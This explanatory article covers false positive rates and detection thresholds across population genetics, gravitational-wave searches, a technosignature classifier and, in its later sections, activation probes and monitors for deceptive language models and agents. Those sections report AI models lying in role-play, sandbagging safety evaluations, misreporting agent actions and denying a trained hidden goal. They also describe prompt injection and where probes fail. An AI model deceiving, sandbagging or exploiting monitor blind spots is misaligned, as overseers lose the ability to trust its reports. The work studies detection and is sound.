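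| Humans, bottleneck, new mutation | Tajima's D | 58% | 92% | 4.2 |
| Humans, constant size, new mutation | Diversity | 0% | 80% | 10.0 |
| Humans, constant size, new mutation | Tajima's D | 14% | 83% | 8.6 |

The scan flags 10 loci in every row, but the number of selected loci among them ranges from 3 to 10. Ten loci picked at random would include 0.5 selected loci on average, so even the worst row is about six times better than chance. But a geneticist with real data has only the 10 flags and cannot tell which row applies. Teshima and colleagues say the error rates cannot be determined in practice because the approach specifies no model.

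The miss rates make the statistics look worse than they are, because a 1 percent cutoff flags only 10 loci and so misses at least 80 percent of the 50 selected ones, however good the statistic is. A 5 percent cutoff flags 50 loci, as many as are selected, so each false flag means one missed locus and the miss rate equals the false discovery rate. In maize, both rates were 8.3 percent for diversity and 20.3 percent for Tajima's D when selection acted on a new mutation, but 73.8 and 82.2 percent when it acted on an existing variant. Loosening the cutoff further catches more selected loci but adds many false flags. Even with a new mutation, the miss rate in maize fell below 10 percent only when the false discovery rate was above 40 percent.

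A population's history also affects the false discovery rate. With diversity as the statistic, the human bottleneck raised the rate from 0 to 21 percent at the same cutoff. Two populations can therefore yield equally long lists of candidates with very different shares of false positives, and comparing the lists could mislead a researcher about where selection was more common.

The selected loci that a scan finds are also a biased sample. Selection that began only 400 generations ago left almost no trace in these statistics, and selection is harder to detect where recombination, the shuffling of DNA between chromosomes, is frequent. Genes for one biological process may therefore dominate a list because selection on them was easy to detect, rather than because it was common. Teshima and colleagues suspect that real error rates are higher than in their simulations, since most useful mutations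 probably have smaller effects than the ones they simulated. They also gave every locus the same mutation rate, which makes diversity look more reliable as a test for selection than it would if rates varied, because a low mutation rate also lowers diversity.

### A list of 385 human genes

Kelley and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that precision could be as low as 3 percent when selection was weak and had affected few loci. They then scanned 14,589 human genes, using 1.58 million variable positions in 71 people. In each of three groups they took the genes in the lowest 1 percent for Tajima's D, which gave 135 genes in European Americans, 130 in Han Chinese and 141 in African Americans. Together the lists contained 385 different genes.

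The total depends only on the 1 percent rule and how much the lists overlap. Three lists picked at random would have shared about 4 genes and produced a total of about 402 candidates, slightly more than the real statistic did.

The overlap between groups is more informative than the total number of candidates. Kelley and colleagues counted a gene as shared if its Tajima's D was in the lowest 1 percent in one group and the lowest 5 percent in another. Of the 213 candidates with data in all three groups, 41 percent were shared, compared with roughly 10 percent expected if the groups were unrelated. This shows that Tajima's D picks up something persistent about these genes, but it need not be selection. Human groups share much of their ancestry, and a gene in a region of low recombination may have an extreme value in all of them without selection.

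To estimate how many candidates were false, Kelley and colleagues estimated how often neutral DNA would fall below the same cutoffs. They simulated neutral genes under simple population histories, which gave false discovery rates of 14 percent for European Americans, 16 percent for Han Chinese and 53 percent for African Americans. They also took about 12,000 regions outside genes in each group, with lengths and numbers of variable positions similar to those of the genes. If 0.5 percent of these regions fall below a cutoff that 1 percent of genes fall below, chance could account for half of the flagged genes. This comparison gave false discovery rates of 50, 61 and 60 percent for the three groups, in the same order.

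Kelley and colleagues treat the two sets of figures as likely lower and upper bounds. Their simulations understate the number of false candidates because the simulated histories were too simple, which makes extreme values look rarer under neutrality than they are. Using regions outside genes as a null overstates the number because those regions can be under selection themselves. The gap for one list is wide, from 14 to 50 percent, but either figure is more informative than the list's length.

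### The case for picking candidates from the tail

Kelley and colleagues still defend tail scans for choosing which genes to study next, as long as researchers accept that a substantial share of the candidates may be false. Even with a false discovery rate of 60 percent, 4 in 10 flagged genes would be real targets of selection. A laboratory that can afford to examine 20 genes would find far more real targets by choosing from that list than by choosing at random, unless selection is very common. In the maize simulations, too, the tail usually contained several loci worth pursuing.

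The candidates then need to pass a test that a gene with an extreme value by chance would probably fail. Kelley and colleagues sequenced parts of five candidate genes and found that, among European Americans, Tajima's D was significantly low in three and close to significance in the other two. This confirmed that the original measurements were sound, but it was a weak test of selection. It used the same statistic in the same population, so a gene with a low value by chance would probably have one again.

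Agreement with a different statistic is better evidence. About 20 percent of the European American candidates were also in the top 5 percent of another team's scan, which looked for long shared stretches of DNA instead of rare variants. The figures for the other two populations were 15 and 9 percent. Random genes would have matched 5 percent of the time.

Some recent scans build this kind of check into the rule. *Adaptative Introgression and Local Adaptation Sweep Through High- and Low-Elevation Senecio Species*, a study of plants on Mount Etna, accepts a region only if two methods both flag it as an outlier, so it loses regions that only one method detects. If two statistics each flagged 1 percent of loci and were independent under neutrality, about 1 locus in 10,000 would be on both lists by chance. The number of shared loci can therefore rise and fall with the signal, although statistics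 computed from the same DNA are rarely independent.

Other scans use a percentile cutoff alone. *Detecting recent selective sweeps while controlling for mutation rate and background selection* lists the most extreme 0.2 percent of regions in nine Europeans, and acknowledges that nobody formally tested to what extent these regions are outliers.

### Neutral loci as the reference set

The regions outside genes in Kelley and colleagues' study are in effect a different reference set, one that selection is less likely to have affected. Lotterhos and Whitlock (2014), in *Evaluation of demographic history and neutral parameterization*, tested how well such a set works with FST, which measures how much the frequencies of genetic variants differ between populations. A locus with an unusually high FST may have helped populations adapt to different environments.

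Lotterhos and Whitlock simulated a species spread across a square landscape under four histories. In one, all populations exchanged migrants equally. In another, individuals moved only short distances. In the other two, the species had recently expanded from one or two refuges, as many species did after the last ice age. They adjusted the simulations to give an average FST of about 0.05 in all four, so any difference in errors came from the history. Each data set had 10,000 loci, of which 0, 100 or 1,000 were under selection, and they sampled 20 individuals from each of 75 populations.

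Lotterhos and Whitlock then searched for outliers with three widely used or promising programs, BayeScan, FDIST2 and FLK, at their default settings. Each program has its own model of how FST varies among neutral loci. The cutoffs were set so that 1 percent of flagged loci should have been false, but in some cases over 90 percent were. After an expansion from refuges, BayeScan and FDIST2 flagged as many as 5 to 15 percent of the neutral loci, and FLK flagged 1 to 3 percent. Neighbouring populations shared a recent history, so the 75 samples carried less independent information than the models assumed, and neutral FST values varied more than expected.

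When Lotterhos and Whitlock gave FDIST2 the true mean FST of the neutral loci, its false positives at high FST increased in every history except the one with equal migration. With the default settings, selected loci had raised the estimated mean, which partly compensated for the model's narrow spread.

Ranking the loci and flagging the top 1 percent made the programs comparable, including a fourth, Bayenv2, which has no significance test of its own. Lotterhos and Whitlock nevertheless caution against this method, because its error rates depend on how many loci are truly under selection.

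The best results came from comparing each locus with a large set of neutral ones. A locus's p-value is the share of neutral loci with a statistic at least as extreme. If 20 of 10,000 neutral loci have an equal or higher FST, the p-value is 0.002. After a correction for the number of tests, all four programs flagged at most 2 in 1,000 neutral loci, regardless of the population's history. The neutral loci had undergone the same migrations and expansions as the others, so their FST values already included the effects that the models got wrong.

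This was an ideal case because Lotterhos and Whitlock knew which loci were neutral. In practice, some loci in the reference set will have been under selection, which raises the threshold and causes the scan to miss some real targets. The method also requires thousands of neutral loci, and researchers must choose them before looking at the results. Dropping the most extreme loci and calling the rest neutral would make the null distribution too narrow and flag too many of the tested loci. The neutral loci should also resemble the tested ones in other respects, such as recombination rate. In Teshima and colleagues' simulations, matching that rate made selection substantially easier to detect.

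When the cutoff comes from a null, a high number of flags can also mean that the null is wrong. In The Molecular Ecologist's *Are population genomic scans for locally adapted loci too successful?* (2018), the biologist Jeremy Yoder discusses a review of 66 papers, some of which had flagged almost a quarter of their loci as FST outliers. Adaptation might really be that widespread, but Yoder also considers whether the papers may have modelled the populations' histories incorrectly. Lotterhos and Whitlock's results make that explanation hard to dismiss.

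Repeating a scan is one way to check its results. *The population genetics of convergent adaptation in maize and teosinte* set its thresholds from simulated histories, then took a second sample of maize and of teosinte, its wild relative, at one site. About 67 percent of the flagged regions in maize and 80 percent in teosinte appeared in both samples. The study concludes that a non-trivial number of its other flagged regions are probably false positives.

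### Sliding one detector's record against the other

Gravitational-wave astronomers have no equivalent of neutral loci, so they make a null from the detector data itself. Abbott (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, explains that nobody can shield a detector to record pure noise, because gravitational waves pass through everything. Astronomers also can't calculate the noise from theory, since it changes over time and includes bursts that don't follow a bell curve.

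LIGO has two detectors in the United States, at Hanford and Livingston. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between them, so the search keeps only events that appear in both records within about that time, and ranks them by a statistic that is higher for more convincing events. To find out how often noise alone would produce such a pair, astronomers shift the time stamps of one record by more than 10 milliseconds and repeat the search. The shift separates the two recordings of any real wave, so any pairs the search now finds are coincidences between unrelated events. Each new shift provides another stretch of signal-free data.

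On 14 September 2015, both detectors recorded a signal, named GW150914, that swept upward in pitch for a fifth of a second. It reached Livingston about 7 milliseconds before Hanford. To judge it, the astronomers used 16 days of data from the two detectors. They applied about 10 million time shifts to these data to produce the equivalent of 608,000 years of background (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016, *GW150914*).

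*The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015) describes the arithmetic for shifts in steps of 0.1 seconds. A record of length T allows T / 0.1 different shifts, each of which yields another T of background:

total background = T² / 0.1, with T in seconds.

For 16 days of data, this gives 13.8 million shifts and about 606,000 years of background, close to the reported figure. Because T is squared, doubling the data quadruples the background.

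No coincidence in the background ranked as high as GW150914. Because the search sorted events into three classes, each of which could produce a false alarm, the astronomers divided the 608,000 years of background by 3 and reported a false alarm rate below one in 203,000 years. The probability that noise would produce such an event in 16 days was less than about 2 in 10 million. A second search, which looked for bursts of any shape, used more than 1.6 million shifts to build a background of 67,400 years and found a false alarm rate below one in 22,500 years. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) reports that this background did not depend on the size of the shift or on when the data were collected, as expected if the shifted coincidences are due to chance.

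The second-ranked event in the same 16 days had a false alarm rate of one in 2.3 years. Noise would produce an event that strong in about 2 percent of 16-day periods. A rule that flagged the two highest-ranked events would have treated them alike, although their false alarm rates differ by a factor of nearly 100,000.

Time shifts can misestimate the background in two ways. A real wave in one record can line up with noise in the shifted record and be counted as background, which makes the false alarm rate look too high and the claim more cautious than necessary. A disturbance on Earth that reached both detectors at nearly the same moment could produce a false discovery, because shifting the records would separate its two traces, as it does for a real wave, and leave such events out of the background. The astronomers therefore also checked seismometers, magnetometers, radio receivers and other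 sensors at both sites. No disturbance during the second around GW150914 was large enough to explain more than 6 percent of the signal's amplitude.

A search of this kind can also find no signal. *Reducing False Alarms in Searches for Gravitational Waves from Coalescing Binary Systems* (2008) describes a search of earlier LIGO data that used 50 time shifts, moving one detector's record by 5 seconds and another's by 10 at the first step. The number of coincidences in the unshifted data was consistent with the background, so the search found no sign of a gravitational wave.

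Astronomers now apply time shifts as data arrive. *PyCBC Live* (2018) describes a system that estimates the background from five-hour periods, enough to measure false alarm rates down to one in 100 years. Its threshold for alerting other observatories is one false alarm per two months. In LIGO's first observing run, the statistic corresponding to this rate stayed between 8.55 and 8.75 from one period to the next. By contrast, *DANTE* acknowledges that its percentile cut does not by itself establish a false discovery rate or correct for the number of recordings searched.

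### Controls and injected signals in a search for alien technology

A null shows how often a detector raises false alarms, but not whether it would find a real signal. To test that, researchers add known signals to real data and count how many the detector finds. LIGO also uses this kind of positive control, moving its mirrors with a laser to imitate a passing gravitational wave.

Searches for technosignatures, or signs of technology beyond Earth, depend heavily on such tests because nobody has found one yet. One survey of 1,327 stars produced 51 million radio hits above its threshold, and none passed closer inspection. Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, examined a neural network that sorts radio recordings from the Green Bank telescope. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the network's scores on 10,800 signal-free recordings, or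 0.1309 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Imran first ran 300 recordings with no added signal through the network, and 4 crossed the threshold, which is consistent with the 3 expected at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The check is loose, though, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.5 to 3.4 percent. The network had also been trained on most of these recordings.

The network also flagged 663 of 1,200 recordings that contained an artificial signal of the kind it had trained on, a recall of 55 percent. A score unrelated to the signal would have flagged about 12. Together, the two checks show that the threshold flags recordings without a signal at roughly its nominal rate and that the score responds to signals of this kind.

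Imran then injected ten other kinds of pattern at five brightness levels into the same 300 recordings, 15,000 injections in all. Five kinds imitated signals from a distant transmitter. The network caught up to 90 percent of the S-shaped signals, but it flagged pulsed signals and broadband bursts no more often than recordings with nothing added, however bright they were. Failing to find signals of those two kinds with this network would therefore not be evidence that none exist. More surprisingly, recall for a signal of the familiar kind fell from 59 percent to 9 percent as it became brighter. Imran does not know why, but suspects that the injections differed from the training data in how the recordings were rescaled.

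The other five kinds imitated interference from Earth. The network rejected four of them but flagged up to 63 percent of the fifth, a thin line that drifts quickly in frequency. The 1 percent false positive rate held only for the kinds of recording used to set the threshold.

Imran tried to remove these false alarms with a second filter. The telescope alternates between pointing at a star and away from it, and a signal from the star should appear only when the telescope points at the star. The filter measured the contrast between the two positions and kept a detection only if that contrast exceeded the 99th percentile of the 300 signal-free recordings. At the brightness where interference had been most troublesome, false alarms from the drifting line fell from 63 percent to 0.7 percent.

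The filter also removed almost all the genuine signals. Across all the injections, it kept 6 of 502 false alarms (1.2 percent) and 25 of 1,775 genuine detections (1.4 percent), both close to the 1 percent that a useless score would pass at this cutoff. The filter averaged each recording over time before comparing the two directions, which smeared drifting signals until they barely stood out from the background. Imran had decided beforehand that the filter would fail if it lowered recall by more than 10 percentage points, and the loss exceeded that limit. A different cutoff would not have fixed this, because the AUROC between genuine signals and the drifting interference was only 0.60.

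## Deception probes set to a 1 percent false positive rate

Researchers who want to catch language models lying face the same calibration problem Imran had with radio recordings. They often use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These might differ between a lie and an honest answer even when the two look alike as text. A researcher can set the threshold for the probe's score so that it flags 1 percent of ordinary chat. But lies tend to come up in conversations about money, crime or secrets, which also contain many honest answers.

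### How the Llama probe works

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version on pairs of contrasting instructions and another on simple role-play scenarios. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the first recipe:

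1. Take a factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Feed it to the model as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer for every token (a word or part of a word) in the statement except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts, from a token's activations, which instruction the model had received.

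The words are the same under both instructions, so the classifier can't rely on them. Dropping the last five tokens usually removes the part that makes the statement true or false. That leaves the instruction's effect on the activations.

For Llama, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layer 22 of 80. At that layer, each token has a list of activations x, and the probe computes

token score = w · x + b,

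where w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The score of a response is the average over its tokens, so a short lie in a long, otherwise honest response may hardly raise it.

### The threshold and the results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of Llama's responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions unrelated to deception, scored above it. They then tested the probe on responses that Llama had written itself in more realistic settings. In one, Llama plays a trading bot that can act on an insider tip and must then explain the trade to its boss (80 honest and 91 deceptive responses). Another covers sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a safety evaluation (512 honest and 420 deceptive). A third covers role-play (84 honest and 203 deceptive).

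AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets, and the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses at the chosen threshold. The 1 percent false positive rate was set by design, but recall could have taken any value. A score unrelated to deception would have flagged about 1 of the 91 deceptive insider-trading responses, while a recall of 95 percent means flagging about 86.

That is strong evidence of a signal, but it comes from comparing deceptive responses with everyday chat, and the two differ in much more than honesty. A detector of financial vocabulary might also flag most of the insider-trading responses and only 1 percent of chat. The AUROC makes this explanation unlikely, because it compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the same setting, but it does not measure how many of those honest responses score above the threshold.

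### What 1 percent becomes on honest responses

The share flagged is evidently more than 1 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that the probe flags far fewer of the Alpaca responses, and they infer that it may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself.

The published ranges put only loose limits on the rate. Let F be the share of honest responses that the probe flags in a test set. Every flagged honest response outscores every deceptive response that the probe misses. If we pair honest and deceptive responses at random, the honest one therefore scores higher in at least F × (1 − recall) of the pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the deceptive one scores higher, so

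F ≤ (1 − AUROC) / (1 − recall).

The table applies this limit to the ends of the published ranges, which may come from different test sets. It also gives the value F would have if honest and deceptive scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Recall at the threshold | Honest responses flagged, bell curves | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.96 | 99% | 44% | 100% |
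| 0.999 | 95% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 2% | 10% |

These rates are calculated rather than measured, but they show that a probe with an AUROC of 0.96, a recall of 95 percent and a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent could still easily flag one in five honest responses about fraud.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured false positive rates for the same Llama probes on honest responses designed to resemble deception. In one test, Llama played an actor rehearsing a scene and recited a student's made-up excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes flagged 87 to 100 percent of responses in four such tests, which included recitals, sarcasm and a game of giving only wrong answers. They flagged less than 36 percent when Llama translated or paraphrased a lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When Llama spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged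 96 percent of responses and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4 percent.

Gupta and colleagues built these tests to provoke errors, so the rates don't predict how many false alarms an operator would see in normal use. Many of the responses also contain false statements, and a detector of falsehoods would be right to flag those. A detector of intent to deceive would not, since nobody in the scene is trying to fool the user. The 1 percent clearly doesn't carry over from Alpaca to this kind of text. (Monitors of AI agents have a similar problem when traffic changes.)

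### Doubts about the labels

Recall also depends on what the labels count as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. Chughtai, who also worked on the Llama probe, and the other two researchers doubt that the insider-trading test is a clear example. The prompt gives Llama an elaborate role, so Llama may be following an instruction to act as a dishonest trader without trying to mislead the real user.

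Smith and colleagues found some evidence that models can recognise such fictions. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, and asked what job each prompt's author probably had. The model often answered that the author was an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. Asking directly may make a model more suspicious, so its answers don't show what it assumed during the original task.

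If the labels mark role-played lies, a recall of 95 percent is evidence that the probe detects role-played lies. It might also detect strategic lies, but testing that would require examples that researchers can label with confidence, and Smith and colleagues argue that there are not yet enough of them.

### Probes on other datasets and smaller models

Natarajan and colleagues applied the original recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one part of MASK. The probe also flagged a truthful answer that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

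They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, far more than the layer, the training facts or the choice of tokens. One probe chosen on separate samples raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the highest of 16 results is partly due to luck.

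To check how much was luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45 percent of trials, compared with about 6 percent by chance. On synthetic data, the probe written for a given kind of deception beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. Targeting therefore seems to help if an operator knows in advance what kind of deception to look for.

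Probes can fail completely on datasets they weren't trained on. In 2026 an independent researcher reproduced all nine AUROCs published for the Llama probe from its released scores, then applied the method to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained a probe on each of the three test sets and tested it on the other two. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out responses from the same set, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different set. On the sandbagging set, probes trained on role-play usually scored honest responses higher than deceptive ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The responses these probes flag would probably include fewer lies than a random sample.

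The researcher cautioned that these results do not show that the findings for the 70-billion-parameter model are wrong. The small models read lies that Llama had written instead of producing their own, and the role-play responses are free text while the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. Model size may also matter, since Boxo and Yoo (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion.

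Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. At two-thirds of the model's depth, a logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about matters such as whether it was human, but only 0.13 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. New probes trained on part of each dataset reached between 0.75 and 1.00 on the rest. The activations therefore contained usable information about each kind of lie, even where a probe trained on other data failed to detect it.

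*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes the same failure, with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks that collapse when the data change, and studies its causes in Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. One possible cause is that probes rely on surface features of their training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions a probe weights most heavily appear to encode such features, while those that transfer seem to encode the contrast more abstractly. These results leave open how well the Llama probe would do on a full set of transfer tests, but they are reason enough not to assume that its recall carries over. (A probe with thousands of weights can also fit noise, which researchers can check with shuffled labels.)

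### Larger probes and tests on agents

Later work has moved from single responses to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put them under pressure, for example by making a tool fail. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of that agent's actions. One agent reported deleting a batch of emails when it had deleted none.

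For the probe test, Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts from Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activations. Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, within the range of the Llama probe. But at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9 percent). It caught 21 at a 2 percent threshold and all 37 at 5 percent. Because the false positive rate is per turn and a run averages 16 turns, the share of honest runs with at least one flag could be well above 5 percent.

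The reference set may explain part of the difference from Llama's 95 to 99 percent. An agent's neutral turns probably score closer to its deceptive turns than everyday chat does, which would raise the threshold. A threshold set to a nominal 1 percent false positive rate can therefore be low enough to flag nearly every lie along with many honest responses, or high enough to miss most lies.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer with more data and larger probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood and trained probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. They tested the probes on agents given a normal task and a hidden harmful one. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

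Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of honest steps in the same test environment, so the 1 percent false positive rate applies to honest work of the kind the probe has to judge. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than did Kimi K3, a language model that read the transcript. An operator might not get the same result, because the threshold came from the test data. Hollinsworth and colleagues still expect that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

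### The case for probes as one layer

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call probes promising for monitoring but insufficient as a robust defence. Some of the probe's errors have no obvious explanation, including one where it flagged a plainly honest response. GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, did about as well as the probe, even though the team had spent more effort refining the probe. The researchers were unsure whether probes would work when the transcript contains no sign of a lie.

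The main argument for reading a model's activations is that they may reveal deception that its text does not. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question and to deny having this goal. A monitor that reads the denial has nothing to check it against, but the activations may differ from those behind an honest denial. FAR.AI also argues that probes need very little compute and do not require a second model that is both powerful and trustworthy. It recommends combining them with monitors that read text, partly because probes may generalise worse.

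A probe that takes little compute can be useful even when most of its flags are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and the probe has a recall of 95 percent and an actual false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 1,094 responses, of which 95 are deceptive, a precision of about 9 percent. A monitor that takes more compute can then check only the flagged 1.1 percent of responses, which include 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. If the false positive rate is actually 20 percent, the monitor has to check about 20,000 responses to cover the same 95.

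### A model that never deceives

Suppose a company runs the Llama probe on a model that never deceives anyone. The model writes 100,000 responses a day. About 95,000 resemble the Alpaca responses, and the probe flags 1 percent of them. The other 5,000 involve subjects such as fiction, negotiation and fraud, and the probe flags 20 percent of them, as in the first row of the table above.

The operator's dashboard shows about 1,950 alerts a day, an alert rate of 1.95 percent. When the operator opens a few, many are stories about liars or advice on scams, so the probe appears to be working. With a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates a prevalence of about 1 percent, or roughly 1,000 deceptive responses a day. If the operator instead resets the threshold each day to flag the top 1 percent of that day's scores, the dashboard shows 1,000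 alerts every day.

A second model with the same traffic deceives users in 100 of its everyday responses. At a recall of 95 percent, these responses add about 94 alerts, for a total of about 2,044. But the daily count varies by about 42 in either direction by chance, and replacing 500 everyday chats with requests for fiction would add about as many alerts as the lies do, so the operator can't tell from the count which model is honest.

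Reviewers can estimate how many alerts are real by checking a random sample against independent records. If they check 300 alerts and find no deception, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of alerts, or about 20 a day, are real. They also need to sample the responses the probe did not flag to estimate how many lies it misses.

The operator could also audit behaviour without the probe. Zhang and colleagues did this by comparing agents' reports with execution records. For one model, Claude Opus 5, the judge found no deception in the 472 runs on which it reached a verdict. If the judge was right, the model's true rate of deception on such tasks is probably below about 0.6 percent.

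Honest responses about fiction and fraud would be a better reference set than Alpaca. If the probe flags 20 percent of confirmed honest responses on these subjects, the operator should expect about 1,000 alerts from the 5,000 responses about them even if all of them are honest, which would account for the apparent 1 percent prevalence.

Finally, the operator needs to know that the probe would flag a lie from this model, and a model that never lies provides no examples to test it on. One solution is to train a copy to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny this goal when asked. At a threshold with a 2 percent false positive rate, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to enterprise customers.

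When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally but still denied having the goal. The probe flagged 2 percent of these denials, the rate expected from an honest model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers may in some sense not believe it has the goal, in which case the denial is not a lie. An operator who tested the model only as a free customer would have seen no elevated flag rate, even though the same model was misleading enterprise customers.

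## Misuse and agent monitors when traffic differs from the calibration data

Companies that offer language models run misuse monitors, which look for users seeking help with, for example, a cyberattack, and agent monitors, which look for AI agents about to do something harmful. Developers usually set the threshold on a reference set, which they call calibration data, and rely on the false positive rate staying the same in use. The deception probe's rate changed because honest text about fraud scores higher than everyday chat. Agent monitors have two further problems: a single task gives them many chances to raise an alarm, and the reference set may contain too few independent tasks to set a threshold at all.

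### Four settings and the unit of an alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited monitors in four settings. In each, Gao compared a text-only monitor, an activation probe, and a combination of the two.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it computes the score | One unit | Signal-free units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether an input involves high stakes | On the input | One input | 69 |
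| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Before the response begins | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an attacker's hidden instruction | After the agent reads the instruction, before it acts | One attack case, tried ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent's task will fail | Before each browser action | One task template | 23 |

AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent's tools return, such as an email. The agent's output is partly random, so Gao ran each case ten times. The same case could include both safe attempts and unsafe ones, in which the agent obeyed the attacker. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts does. A case with both kinds of attempt enters both counts.

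The choice of unit matters because false alarms accumulate. Suppose each safe attempt has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them raise at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n.

If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 22.6 percent for 5 attempts, 40.1 percent for 10 and 64.2 percent for 20. The agent runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns, and a 5 percent rate per turn would give a run of that length a 56 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

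Attempts at the same case are seldom independent. With ten attempts per case and a 5 percent false alarm rate per attempt, the rate per case can range from 5 percent, if the alarms always occur together, to 50 percent, if they never do. An operator who knows only the rate per attempt can't work out the rate per case, however many attempts are in the data. The operator can fix this by calibrating on cases, taking the highest score among each case's safe attempts and setting the threshold from those maximums.

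The right unit depends on how much work an alarm creates. If a reviewer examines a whole task whenever any part of it raises an alarm, the task is the right unit. Gao chose ten attempts as a stress test for systems that retry their tasks, and warns that the results don't apply to an agent that runs each task once.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A percentile of a small reference set is an unreliable guide to the true false positive rate. If a threshold leaves exactly 5 of 100 signal-free units above it, its true false positive rate is higher than 5 percent about 62 percent of the time. Gao uses an established statistical method that keeps this risk to 5 percent:

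1. Score m independent signal-free units, and use the r-th highest score as the cutoff. Only scores above the cutoff raise an alarm.
2. Let q be the true tail mass, meaning the share of all signal-free units, including future ones, that score above the cutoff. This is the true false positive rate.
3. Replace each of the m scores with the share of all signal-free units that score above it. If there are no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.
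4. The highest score has the smallest share, so q is the r-th smallest of m uniform random numbers. That quantity follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, which has a mean of r / (m + 1).
5. Choose the largest r for which the chance that q exceeds the limit is at most 5 percent.

A score equal to the cutoff raises no alarm, so ties can only make q smaller, and the Beta distribution is then an upper bound.

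The chance in step 5 can be calculated without the Beta distribution. The r-th smallest number exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r of the m numbers fall below α. The strictest possible cutoff is the highest score, where r = 1, and q then exceeds α only if all m numbers do. The chance of that is (1 − α)^m. Keeping it to 5 percent requires

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

For a limit of 5 percent this is 58.4, so at least 59 units are needed. A 10 percent limit requires 29, a 1 percent limit requires 299 and a 0.1 percent limit requires 2,995. These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and meeting them does not ensure that the threshold catches anything.

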